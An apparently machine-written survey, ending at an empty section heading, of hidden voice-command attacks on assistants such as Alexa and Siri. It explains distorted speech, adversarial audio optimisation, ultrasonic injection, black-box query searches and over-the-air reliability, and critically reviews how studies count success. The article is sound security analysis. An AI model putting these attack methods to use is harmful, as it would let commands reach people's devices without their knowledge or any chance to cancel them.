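# Hidden voice-command attacks on voice assistants: cost, reliability, reach and survival through model updates

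## How a voice assistant hears, and what a hidden command is

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, is software that carries out spoken requests. It runs on phones, watches, cars and household smart speakers. A hidden command is a sound that the assistant takes as an instruction but people nearby don't recognize as one. They may hear nothing, a burst of noise, or a song.

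Researchers have built hidden commands since the mid-2010s, almost always in laboratories. Anyone who can make a sound near a listening device can try to instruct it, but an owner who overhears an ordinary spoken command can cancel it, as Carlini, Mishra and colleagues noted in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016). Hidden commands appeal to attackers because they deny the owner that chance. It is much less clear whether they could work cheaply and repeatedly against devices in real homes, or whether they would still work after the vendor changes the model behind the assistant. Both questions depend on how the assistant turns a sound into an action.

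### From microphone to action

When someone asks a smart speaker for tomorrow's weather, the sound flexes a thin membrane in the microphone, and the movement produces a small varying voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of human hearing, and a converter samples what remains many thousands of times a second, turning the request into a list of numbers.

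By default the device does not send those numbers anywhere until a wake-word detector, a small model that runs all the time, finds the assistant's name in them. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental activations, reports that the detector for the wake word "Computer" on an Amazon Echo was smaller than 2 MB. A model that small makes mistakes, so vendors check its detections with larger ones. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, which cover the current Alexa+, the cloud rechecks the start of the audio with more computing power and ends the stream if it does not find the wake word. In an article from the time of iOS 17, Apple describes four stages for Siri: an always-on detector, a larger checker on the main processor, a comparison with the owner's voice on personal devices such as iPhones, and a final check of the whole utterance for signs that the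 speaker was not addressing Siri.

Vendors built these checks to prevent accidental activations, and they do that well. The survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021) reports that Google's server-side check cut false alarms drastically while missing only slightly more genuine wake words. The checks also make attacks harder, because an attacker's sound has to get past all of them as well as the model that transcribes the request. An attacker can get around them by playing the wake word separately or by waiting until the owner has opened a conversation. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, which lets the user make further requests without repeating the wake word.

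Next, the recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, turns the sound into text. It cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, usually of about 20 milliseconds, and reduces each frame to a few numbers that describe how the energy spreads across frequencies. This step, called feature extraction, is usually modelled on the human ear, with more weight on the frequencies that carry speech. A neural network then assigns each frame a set of probabilities over characters or speech sounds. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), gives an example in which the word "lock" might emerge as "llo-ockk". A decoder collapses such strings into words, often with help from a language model that favours likely word sequences.

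Language understanding software takes the transcript, works out that the user wants a forecast for tomorrow, and calls the weather service. Had the words been about a door lock or a purchase, it would have called something else. (Some newer assistants replace the separate transcription step with an audio language model, which takes sound directly as input.)

### Three ways to hide a command

The oldest type of hidden command is speech distorted until people cannot understand it. It exploits feature extraction, which discards so much of the original sound that many different sounds, some of them gibberish to people, produce nearly the same features. Carlini and colleagues converted spoken phrases into features and then back into sound, which removes much of what people rely on and keeps what the machine uses. Two phones running Google's recogniser recognised the distorted version of "OK Google"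 in 38 of 40 trials, about as often as the normal one, while the share of correct human transcriptions fell from 89% to 22%.

In the same test, the researchers believed they had made another phrase, an emergency-call command, unintelligible, but 94% of the transcriptions by paid listeners captured its meaning, more than for the undistorted version. The researchers knew what the recording was supposed to contain, and anyone who knows that is a poor judge of whether the command is hidden, so claims of concealment based on the attackers' own listening deserve little weight.

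Carlini and colleagues did better with CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose workings they could inspect. They built sounds directly from its statistical description of speech. Listeners made 377 attempts to transcribe these sounds, and the researchers judged that only one captured the meaning. When they placed such a sound between two ordinary spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, and the rest apparently took it for noise. People in the room can clearly hear a hidden command of this kind, and may well wonder what the noise was.

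A less conspicuous approach slightly alters a sound that people expect to hear, such as a song or a stranger's speech. Listeners still hear the original sound, but the recogniser outputs the attacker's text. Such a recording is an adversarial example, an input altered by optimisation so that a model gives an output chosen by the attacker. The attack mainly exploits a weakness in the neural network rather than in its input features.

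Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, modelled a microphone's output as

output = A · s + B · s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants of the hardware. A perfect microphone would have B equal to zero. Real ones do not, and the squared term multiplies the frequencies in the sound with one another, which creates new frequencies at their sums and differences. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) gives the simplest case: tones at 25 and 30 kHz, both beyond human hearing, leave a 5 kHz tone in the recording. Zhang and colleagues used the same effect to make whole spoken commands appear inside the device. The low-pass filter does not help, because it sits after the microphone, and by then the unwanted signal is in the same band as speech. They tried the method on 16 products of the time, including iPhones, an Amazon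 Echo and an Audi car, and across seven speech recognition systems. It needs a loudspeaker that can emit ultrasound, close to the target. Whether hardware or software changes can close this path is a separate matter from any change to the recogniser, which in this case transcribes the command correctly.

Some other attacks fall outside the definition. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also lists commands carried by laser light or electromagnetic waves, which are not sounds. It includes third-party Alexa applications with names that sound like those of legitimate ones, but these applications are not hidden.

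### Plain speech from a television

The best-known case of a broadcast setting off home devices used a command that every viewer could hear. In April 2017, Burger King aired an advertisement in which an actor faced the camera and said, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" (Kell, 2017, *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). Google Home speakers near the television responded as they would to a person.

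Google stopped the Burger King advertisement from activating Google Home in less than three hours, according to NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that the speakers no longer responded to the advertisement but still answered a person who asked the same question. Google had blocked one recording, but the devices could still take instructions from a television.

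Amazon has a standing version of this defence, which matches broadcasts against acoustic fingerprints. Fortune (2018) reported Amazon's claim that, for a broadcast it had not prepared for, its servers could create a fingerprint on the fly and keep 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding. Amazon's current FAQ still lists "Alexa" spoken on radio or television as a cause of false wakes. These episodes show that one broadcast can reach a great many devices when the command is ordinary, clear speech, which recognisers handle best. They don't show that a hidden command would do the same, because every method of hiding a command makes it less clear or depends on particular hardware.

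### Finding the smallest change that works

Adversarial examples need some mathematics, though not much. Call the original sound x, the change d, and the text that the attacker wants T. Write R(x + d) for the text that the recogniser produces from the altered sound. The attacker wants the least audible d for which

R(x + d) = T.

Stated like this the problem is hard to search, because the text either matches or does not, and a failed attempt gives no hint of which way to go. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, followed earlier work on images and replaced the strict condition with a sum:

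minimise A(d) + c · L(x + d, T).

Here A(d) measures how loud the change is relative to the original. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gives to T, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The constant c sets the weight of L relative to A(d), so a larger c puts more emphasis on getting the text right, even if the change is louder.

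An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, can compute the gradient of this sum. For each of the thousands of numbers that make up the sound, the gradient shows whether a tiny increase or decrease would lower the sum, and by how much. The attacker adjusts all these numbers slightly and repeats the process. Developers train recognisers the same way, except that they hold the sound fixed and adjust the model.

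Carlini and Wagner applied this to DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. They tried to make it transcribe each of 100 speech clips as ten different wrong phrases, and every attempt succeeded. The sound they added was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original clip, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

They then made the changes even quieter by revising the loss so that it stopped rewarding further gains once the target character was the most probable one in its frame. The average change fell to 38 decibels below the clip, but the examples now worked reliably only with the simplest decoder. With a more thorough decoder on the same network, the output often resembled the target phrase without matching it. A model's possible inputs fall into regions that produce different outputs. The surface between two regions is the decision boundary,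 and an input's distance from that surface is its margin. A search for the smallest change tends to stop just past the boundary, where the margin is small, so a modest disturbance of the sound or the model can undo the change's effect. An attacker can increase the margin by making a louder change, but this also increases the risk that somebody notices.

### Without the model's internals

Nobody outside the vendors has white-box access to the recognisers behind Alexa or Siri, whose construction Abdullah and colleagues call a closely guarded trade secret. An attacker with black-box access can only submit sounds and observe the output. Each submission is one query.

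In principle, an attacker can estimate gradients from queries by changing one number in the sound, seeing how the output changes, and repeating this for every number. DeepSpeech takes 16,000 samples per second of audio, so a single gradient step for a one-second clip would take about 16,000 queries. Real attacks use fewer. Some use genetic algorithms, which generate a batch of random variants, keep those that come closest to the target, and vary them again. But if a service returns only a transcript, without probabilities, such a search gets little information, because most small changes to the sound don't change the text. Vendors also often charge for queries, and many near-identical clips may alert them.

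Alternatively, the attacker can obtain or train a stand-in recogniser that behaves somewhat like the target, compute gradients on it, and hope that the finished sound also works on the target. This is called transfer, and researchers disagree sharply about how often it happens in speech recognition. Abdullah and colleagues found that optimised examples almost always failed to transfer, while Chen and colleagues reported success under similar settings. Distorted speech depends less on the particular model because different recognisers extract similar features, and ultrasonic commands hardly depend on it at all.

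### Over the line and over the air

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech over the line, meaning that they fed it their altered clips as digital files, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. An attack on a smart speaker in a kitchen has to work over the air. The loudspeaker playing the clip cannot reproduce every detail of the file, walls return echoes, sound weakens with distance, and a dishwasher may add noise. Carlini and colleagues had this problem in 2016, when sounds that Sphinx transcribed correctly from a file failed when played aloud. None worked aloud until they built playback into the optimisation.

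Hidden commands that still work when played through the air are usually easier for people to notice. Researchers often measure how well a command is hidden with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of a wanted sound relative to an unwanted one in decibels, but the figure can't be interpreted without knowing which sounds they compared. For altered music, they normally compare the original with the alteration, so a high value means a quiet change. Chen and colleagues list an attack that hid commands in songs at 14 to 18.6 dB when the audio was fed directly to the recognizer, but only 1.3 to 1.5 dB over the air, where the alteration was nearly as strong as the song. The same column lists Carlini and Wagner's result as −15 to −45 dB because they measured the alteration relative to the original, so one of the quietest attacks can be mistaken for the loudest. In the 2016 phone tests, SNR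 compared the command with the noise of the room, and the phones failed to identify speech below 5 dB.

Hidden commands are still harder to deliver as sound played in a room than as audio files fed directly to the recognizer. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, writes that many attacks are designed for direct digital input and have limited practical value, and judges that the successful over-the-air ones "cannot be considered truly imperceptible". *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) ran all its experiments offline on publicly available models and did not attack any deployed system.

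A recording that has worked once across a room may not work again. The success rate can hide this, because it can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of commands that work at least once. A command that worked once in ten plays has a 10% success rate by the first measure but counts as a success by the second. The recording may also fail in rooms or on hardware that the attacker has never seen, or on assistants from other vendors.

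The last question is whether a hidden command keeps working. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, after the initial effort, they could "reuse the obfuscated audio on that speaker forever". That held for a copy of Sphinx on their own computer, but commercial assistants change. Apple noted in 2017 that its server could update the "Hey Siri" trigger on a phone, and a vendor can replace a recogniser in its cloud without the owner noticing. An update meant only to lower the word error rate, the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong on ordinary speech, may break an attacker's recording by accident. The attacker may then be able to make a new recording that works against the new model, in which case the update has stopped one recording without fixing the weakness.

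## Whether the same recording works each time it is played

The sound that reaches the assistant's microphone varies each time a hidden command is played, even from the same file. Recognisers cope fairly well with ordinary speech played in a room because developers train them to, but hidden commands are more likely to fail. It is hard to tell how much more likely from the published success rates, because researchers have counted successes in different ways.

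### What playback does to a sound

Every loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, so the same file sounds somewhat different on different loudspeaker models. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues also found that their optimisation often produced waveforms with spikes too sharp for a loudspeaker's membrane to follow. Microphones, too, pick up some frequencies more strongly than others.

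The room adds echoes. Some of the sound travels straight to the microphone, and the rest bounces off walls, furniture and people and arrives slightly later. If somebody made a very short click in the room, the microphone would pick up the click followed by a tail of fading copies. That pattern is the room impulse response, h. A digital sound is a long series of samples, and each sample behaves like a small click with its own tail. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, write the sound that arrives at moment n as

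x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m),

where x(m) is sample m of the original, h(n − m) is the strength of its echo after a delay of n − m samples, and the sum runs over all the samples whose echoes have not yet died away. This operation is convolution. The response depends on the size of the room, its surfaces and contents, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so moving a smart speaker along a shelf changes it. Nobody can predict it exactly without access to the room.

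Distance matters because the command gets weaker while the background noise stays the same. In open air, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a command is about 22 decibels weaker at 2 metres than at 15 centimetres.

Recognisers tolerate a good deal of the distortion that playback and re-recording add to ordinary speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) measured a word error rate of only 7.45% for clean speech played through a loudspeaker indoors and re-recorded on smartphones.

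Carlini and Wagner optimised their 2018 adversarial examples on the assumption that the recogniser would receive exactly the file they had made, which left each example with a much smaller margin for error. Playback convolves the added change with the room's response, which spreads each small adjustment into the ones that follow, and then adds noise that may be as strong as the change itself. Carlini and Wagner showed that random noise too weak to alter the transcription of normal clips was enough to stop the recogniser from producing the attacker's text.

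They could restore some resistance to noise and compression by making the change louder. An example that survived artificial noise needed a change about 10 decibels stronger, or roughly three times the amplitude, and one that survived MP3 compression needed a change about 15 decibels stronger. The examples in their paper still failed when played aloud, and they concluded that these posed "a limited real-world threat". They expected later researchers to solve the problem.

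### Optimising for many rooms

One solution is to include real playback in the optimisation. Carlini and colleagues did this with Sphinx in 2016. They played each candidate sound, recorded it, measured how far its features had drifted from the target, corrected for the drift, and repeated. The result suited the loudspeaker and room they used. According to Schönherr and colleagues, a later attack by Yakura and Sakuma also required access to the room during the optimisation. Szurley and Kolter avoided that requirement, but tested their examples only in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. An attacker who can't enter the target's room can't use either method as it stands.

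The other solution is to simulate rooms. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) took what its authors called initial steps in this direction by passing sounds through randomly generated rooms. Schönherr and colleagues built a full attack on the idea, against the open-source recogniser Kaldi. In place of a sound that works in one room, they looked for the sound x′ that gives the highest average over a whole distribution of rooms H:

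maximise E[ P(T | x′ ∗ h) ], with h drawn at random from H.

P is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the attacker's text T, the star stands for convolution, and E means the average. The program draws a box-shaped room with random dimensions, a random echo time, and random positions for the loudspeaker and microphone. It computes the room's response, adjusts the sound to raise P in that room, and then draws another room. An adjustment that relies on one room's echoes lowers P in other rooms, so it tends to cancel out over many rooms, while adjustments that help in almost every room accumulate. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had printed a plastic turtle with a surface optimised over many views at once, and a classifier labelled it a rifle from nearly every angle.

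Each room distorts a sound differently, so a recording that has to work in many rooms needs a larger margin for error, which usually requires a louder change to the audio.

Schönherr and colleagues report that their sounds worked in several kinds of real room, from metres away, and even when only reflections reached the microphone. Sounds made using simulated rooms were also more robust than those made using responses measured in real rooms. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the victim's room. But the researchers assume that the attacker has white-box access, that the recogniser never changes, and that the attacker can make a batch of sounds and keep the most robust ones. Their results don't show how often a single play would work against a commercial assistant.

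Researchers still use the approach, and still find gaps in it. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) simulated transmission through air and background noise while optimising its sounds, then tested them with a consumer loudspeaker, a microphone and an iPhone 12. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which concerns systems that identify people by their voices, says noise, echo and attenuation make sounds prepared before playback lose their effect. It adds that the makers of such sounds cannot allow for small physical effects they don't know about.

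### Trials on real devices

In Carlini and colleagues' 2016 phone tests, which counted every play, Google's recogniser transcribed distorted versions of three phrases correctly 60% of the time and the normal versions 85% of the time. The tests were in a conference room of about 12 by 6 metres, with the loudspeakers roughly 3 metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6. Speakers in the ceiling played background noise recorded in a casino, a shopping mall and elsewhere. The commands reached the phones at about 88 decibels, which is loud for a home and was 15 decibels above the noise.

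Success rates behind that average varied widely between phrases. The distorted wake phrase rarely failed, but the two distorted commands worked in only 18 and 16 of 40 trials. An attacker needs both the wake phrase and a command to work, so if the two succeed or fail independently, the whole sequence works in roughly 40% of attempts. The phones stopped recognising speech at all beyond 3.5 metres.

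They measured repeatability more cleanly in their white-box attack on Sphinx, playing one finished file 100 times from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, with almost no background noise. Sphinx recognised it 82 times. The other 18 plays failed even though Sphinx received nearly the same input each time, with the features of the repeated recordings correlating at above 99%. They had tuned the file for this loudspeaker, so it would probably work less often on other equipment.

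In *Devil's Whisper* (2020), Chen, Yuan and colleagues hid commands in songs, which they played in October 2019 to Google Assistant on iPhones, a Google Home Mini, Microsoft's Cortana on an iPhone, and a first-generation Amazon Echo. They used small portable loudspeakers in two meeting rooms of about 12 and 20 square metres. The songs played at 65 to 75 decibels, about as loud as conversation or music in a living room, over background noise of about 50 decibels. The loudspeakers were 5 to 50 centimetres from the devices, or up to 2 metres from the Echo.

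They counted a recording as successful if the device carried out the command at least twice in 30 plays or fewer. By that rule, they succeeded with 39 of 40 commands on the four assistants. They also published the number of successes for each command, which add up to 629 in 1,170 plays, or 54%. The rate was 40% for Google Assistant, 49% for Cortana, 59% for the Echo and 69% for the Google Home Mini. The least reliable recordings worked in 4 of 30 plays and the most reliable in all 30.

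An earlier round of tests, in July 2019, used undisguised synthetic speech as a control. At distances of 5 to 15 centimetres, the assistants obeyed it in all 80 plays, but obeyed hidden versions of the same eight commands in only 46 of 80. The devices could clearly pick up speech at that range, so the failures came from hiding the commands.

Small changes in the set-up seem to matter a great deal. A song with a hidden request for music worked on the Google Home Mini in 3 of 10 plays in July and 28 of 30 in October. The recording was probably the same, since the ratio of song to alteration was 11.61 decibels in one test and 11.62 in the other. Between the tests, Chen and colleagues changed the loudspeaker and playback device, and Google may have changed its software. The researchers acknowledge that volume, distance and even the brand of loudspeaker can significantly alter the success rate.

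### Distance and noise

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, tested distance more systematically, using synthetic speech distorted to make it hard for people to understand. They played it to a third-generation Echo Dot and to Cortana on a laptop, in a bedroom and in a meeting room. Microsoft has since retired Cortana on Windows, and Amazon has introduced Alexa+. The assistants recognised the following numbers of commands when the speech was played through a Marshall loudspeaker.

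| Distance | Echo, bedroom | Cortana, bedroom | Echo, meeting room | Cortana, meeting room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 30 cm | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 50 cm | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 1 m | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 2 m | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Part of the decline is due to loss of volume. In the bedroom, the sound level at the Echo fell from 76 decibels at 15 centimetres to 57 at 2 metres. But volume does not explain the difference between the rooms. At 1 metre, Cortana received the sound at about 59 decibels in both, yet recognised five commands in the bedroom and two in the meeting room. Cheng and colleagues suspect the meeting room's stronger echoes were the cause, since they had not prepared their sounds for echo. Optimising over simulated rooms was meant to solve this problem.

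The table shows results for only one of three loudspeakers. With the other two, one to three of the seven commands still worked at 2 metres in the meeting room. Across all three loudspeakers, both rooms and both assistants, successes fell from 61 of 84 at 15 centimetres to 25 of 84 at 2 metres. Individual results are erratic. With a JBL loudspeaker in the bedroom, the Echo recognised two commands at 30 centimetres and four at 2 metres. There is no physical reason for recognition to improve with distance, so the difference probably reflects chance in a small sample. At 2 metres, more than half the commands worked in only two of the twelve combinations of loudspeaker, room and assistant, although Cheng and colleagues write that the attack still succeeds more than half the time at that distance.

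They also played white noise, a steady hiss, alongside the commands. Here the signal-to-noise ratio compares the command with the hiss. At a ratio of about 37 decibels, the Echo recognised six of seven commands and Cortana all seven. At 25 decibels, the Echo recognised six and Cortana five, and at 13 decibels each recognised three. At 3 decibels, the Echo still recognised three and Cortana two.

The distance and noise results belong together because an attacker in a home faces both problems at once. The Echo received about 57 decibels at 2 metres. With background noise of about 50 decibels, as in the *Devil's Whisper* rooms, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 7 decibels, which is in the range where fewer than half of the commands worked even at close range. The attacker could turn up the volume, but the people in the room would hear that too. White noise is also a fairly gentle test,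 because a television or a family conversation contains other words that a recogniser can mix up with the command.

The reviewers who accepted *ALIF* for publication raised similar doubts about whether anyone could deploy the attack, citing the sharp drop beyond 15 centimetres and the need for a ratio of about 20 decibels. Cheng and colleagues replied, correctly, that their conditions were in line with those of related work, but this means the same doubts apply to that work.

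### How many plays count as one success

The figures in the table look better than they should, for two reasons. The first is that the seven commands appear to be only those that had already worked as digital files. With the settings used for this test, three of the ten Echo commands and five of the twelve Cortana phrases had failed at that earlier stage. Including them changes the Echo's 6 of 7 at 15 centimetres to 6 of 10, and Cortana's 7 of 7 to 7 of 12. Cheng and colleagues give these lower figures for the same settings elsewhere in the paper.

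The headline success rate on assistants, 69.2%, includes the failures, but it comes from the most successful of fourteen settings. It is the average of the rates for the Echo (8 of 10) and Cortana (7 of 12). Across all fourteen settings, the success rate averaged 51% on the Echo and 45% on Cortana.

The second reason is repetition. In the main assistant test, Cheng and colleagues played each recording up to ten times and counted it as a success if the assistant transcribed it correctly once. Suppose every play has the same chance p of working and the plays are independent. The chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰, so the chance of at least one success is

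1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

Setting this equal to the Echo's 80% gives (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.2, and therefore

p = 1 − 0.2^(1/10) ≈ 0.149.

An attack that succeeds 80% of the time under the ten-play rule may work on only about 15% of individual plays. The attacker would then need nearly seven plays on average for one success.

The same paper's tests on cloud recognisers show how much the rule matters. Cheng and colleagues played each sound three times, recorded it with an ordinary microphone, submitted the recordings, and again required only one success. Their best setting gave 81%, close to the Echo's 80%, but the same calculation with three plays gives about 43% per play.

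These estimates are rough because neither assumption is realistic. Commands are not equally easy, and in *Devil's Whisper* some recordings worked seven times as often as others. Such differences push the true average up. If eight of the Echo commands worked every time and two never did, the ten-play rule would still give 80%, but the success rate per play would also be 80%. If the plays of each command are independent, any mix of easy and hard commands that gives 80% within ten plays must average at least 15% per play.

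The plays are also not independent. Ten plays from the same spot produce almost the same echoes and are subject to similar noise, so a recording that fails once because of the device's position is likely to fail again. Without either assumption, we know only that eight of the ten Echo commands worked at least once in ten attempts. If Cheng and colleagues had played every recording ten times, that result would be consistent with 8 to 80 successes in 100 plays. Ten commands is also a small sample, and the figure comes from the best of several settings.

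The rule in *Devil's Whisper* is no stricter: a command counts as successful if it works at least twice in 30 plays. A recording that works on 15% of plays would pass about 95% of the time, and one that works on only 5 or 6% would have an even chance. The individual counts that Chen and colleagues published show that the recordings did much better than that on average. Without those counts, 39 successful commands out of 40 could have described a very unreliable attack.

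The way the attacker delivers the sound determines whether the single-play rate or the ten-play rate matters more. A television advertisement may run only once in an evening, so the single-play rate matters more. Someone who has taken over a loudspeaker in the victim's home can repeat the recording while the house is empty. If anyone is there, each repetition gives them another chance to notice. Failed attempts can also be conspicuous, because an assistant that wakes but does not understand the command may light up or answer. This kind of partial success is common. In the 2016 tests, the wake phrase worked far more often than the commands. *SUAD* (2025), which tested ultrasound sent through solid surfaces, also found that waking phones was easier than getting them to carry out a command.

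### What a trial in homes would need

Tests in meeting rooms and a single bedroom can show that a recording can work. To estimate how often it would work in practice, researchers would need to test it in many homes, on devices in their usual places. They should play it through equipment an attacker could plausibly use, such as the household's own television, at a volume the residents would accept, and with the usual background noise, including people talking.

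The researchers should fix the recordings in advance, without tuning them to the homes or dropping the ones that fail. They should count every play, report the first play separately, and count a success only when the device wakes and completes the action. They should also play an ordinary spoken command at the same volume to measure how much of the failure comes from the room and how much from hiding the command. Testing 10 plays in each of 30 homes would be much more informative than 300 plays in one home, because repeated plays in the same home give similar results. The researchers should report dates and software versions, and ask the residents afterwards what they heard.

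Studies from 2025 and 2026 include parts of such a trial. For *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), researchers played altered speech through a laptop's speakers to the Google Assistant and Alexa apps on a Redmi phone and to Siri on an iPhone 13 Pro. They tested ten sounds per method, played each one three times, and varied the distance. The devices are recent, but the altered speech was meant to protect speakers' privacy by stopping the assistants from recognising their words. At 10 centimetres, the assistants still transcribed most of the words in some clips.

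*Beyond Waveform Robustness* had a similar goal. Its altered speech produced a word error rate of 78.23% after playback, compared with 7.45% for clean speech, so the alteration clearly still worked when played aloud. But this attack only had to cause transcription errors, which can happen in many ways, while a hidden command must be transcribed as one particular instruction. The test also used a single indoor setting, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. The researchers leave other rooms, devices, distances and noise levels to future work.

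Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to real use in *Piggybacking on Perception*. They played disguised instructions while a person was talking to an assistant built on an audio language model, so the attacker did not have to wake the device but had to compete with the user's voice. On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the instructions succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, but this was in a sandbox, where the model's actions had no real effect. They also varied distance, angle and the overlap with the user's speech in physical tests, and tried selected attacks with volunteers on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. Liu, Li and colleagues describe the physical results as "case-level evidence" and caution that they should be interpreted within the devices and settings tested.

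## What it costs to make a hidden command

An attacker whose recording often fails can play it more times or make a better one. How practical it is to make a better one depends on the money and effort required. Researchers usually report this as a number of queries, because queries are easy to count and cloud companies charge for them. The attacker also needs computing time, test equipment, some expertise, and patience with failed recordings.

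Attackers normally send their queries to a cloud transcription service, not to the assistant. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell such services, and attackers assume that the recogniser a company sells resembles the one behind its assistant, but the two can differ. In 2019, Chen and colleagues found that Amazon's transcription service mistranscribed some plain synthetic commands that an Amazon Echo always recognised.

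### Searching with only the transcript

A search that starts from a harmless sound learns little from transcripts alone, so attackers start at the other end, with an ordinary spoken command that the service already transcribes correctly. They gradually change it into the harmless sound x, and check along the way that the service still hears the command. Writing d for whatever they have to add to x, and T for the attacker's text as before, they try to

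minimise S(d), where S(d) = the size of d if R(x + d) = T, and infinity otherwise.

At the start, d is large and anyone can hear the command. Each query answers one yes-or-no question: does this version still produce T?

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues built a search of this kind, called Occam, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021). Occam generates random changes, keeps the ones that bring the sound closer to x without losing the command, and uses them to estimate which numbers in the clip should change together. A clip contains nearly 100,000 numbers, which form about 5 billion pairs, far too many to learn about from yes-or-no answers. Occam therefore divides the numbers into groups and works on one group at a time.

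Occam used about 30,000 queries per sound and succeeded every time against speech recognition services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. All the tests sent audio directly to the services instead of playing it through a speaker. On average, the harmless sound was 14.37 decibels stronger than the alteration. The search begins with a sound that already works, so the perfect success rate is less impressive than it looks, and the attacker uses the queries to conceal the command better.

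In 2022, Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced the number of queries to at most 1,500 per sound in *When Evil Calls*. They wanted to send hidden commands through video calls, so that the victim's computer would play them to a nearby assistant. Their method, TAINT, also starts with a working command and uses only the transcript. It makes small random changes to the sound, checks whether the command survives each one, and averages the results to estimate a rough gradient. It makes few queries while the sound is far from the decision boundary and more as it gets close, where precision matters. In tests over Zoom, the harmless sound was 16.01 decibels stronger than the alteration with TAINT after 1,500 queries, compared with 9.42 decibels with Occam after 30,000.

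### Training a stand-in for a few phrases

The other method uses the queries to train a stand-in recogniser. The stand-in only needs to behave like the commercial recogniser on a few commands, so the attacker doesn't have to copy the original in full, which would be infeasible.

For *Devil's Whisper*, Chen and colleagues chose ten phrases for each service and synthesised them in 14 voices. They varied the speed, added noise, and submitted the clips to the service, keeping those it transcribed correctly and, for most services, with high confidence. Recognisers differ in which distorted clips they can transcribe correctly, so the remaining clips reflect how the particular target recognises speech. The researchers trained a small local model on these clips and public speech recordings.

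This took about 1,500 queries per service, each with about 25 seconds of audio, or roughly ten hours in total per service. For Google, 4.6 of those hours ended up in the training set. The researchers then optimised each sound alternately on the small model and on a larger, unrelated open-source recogniser. The larger model captured general patterns of speech, and the small one helped fit the sound to the target service.

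The method needed both the larger recogniser and a small model trained on Google's answers. In one test, the full method worked on Google's service for all four commands. Without the larger recogniser, only one of the four worked on the service and none worked on Google's devices, even though the researchers trained the small model on 5,100 queries, more than three times as many as the full method used. In another test with four commands, they kept two local models but trained neither on Google's answers. Again, one command worked on the service and none worked on a Google Home.

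### Getting by with fewer queries

Cheng and colleagues' ALIF, which produced the distorted speech in the distance tests above, needs fewer queries because it changes the command inside a speech synthesiser, before it becomes sound. A synthesiser turns text into a compact description of what to say, and small changes to that description can make the speech much harder for people to follow while a recogniser still identifies the words. For commands played aloud, Cheng and colleagues tried 20 variants in each of ten rounds and submitted each variant with and without added noise, for a total of 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 queries per command.

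Their figure of about 35 queries for attacks over the line covers only one candidate. They made ten candidates per command and kept the best, so a command took about 350 queries. They also tested a version that makes only one query, at the end, to check the result, and it worked for about a third of the phrases.

Part of ALIF's saving comes from an easier goal. Occam and *Devil's Whisper* hide a command inside another sound, while ALIF only has to make speech hard to understand, and it doesn't always succeed. Several reviewers of the ALIF paper found its samples easy to understand and wrote that a study with 20 volunteers was too small to settle the question.

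Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KENKU*, need hardly any queries. Their sum has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's, but its main term doesn't involve the target at all:

minimise D(F(x + d), F(y)) + λ · ‖d‖.

Here y is an ordinary recording of the command, F extracts features of a kind many recognisers use, D measures the distance between two sets of features, and ‖d‖ is the size of the change. The attacker can compute all of this on their own computer. They need queries only to check the finished sounds and to choose λ once for each target, which sets the balance between success and concealment. Wu and colleagues chose λ by repeatedly halving a range of values. That should take about seven rounds, or 70 queries if the attacker tests ten commands in each round. The method worked for all ten of their commands on five commercial services over the line.

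Zheng and colleagues also described NI-Occam, a variant of Occam that makes no queries. It optimises sounds on a local recogniser and relies on them transferring to the target assistants. When played aloud, 52% of the sounds worked across Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, Amazon Echo and an iFlytek assistant. Wu and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, report that the testers woke the assistants by hand and played each sound up to three times.

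### The bill for ten commands

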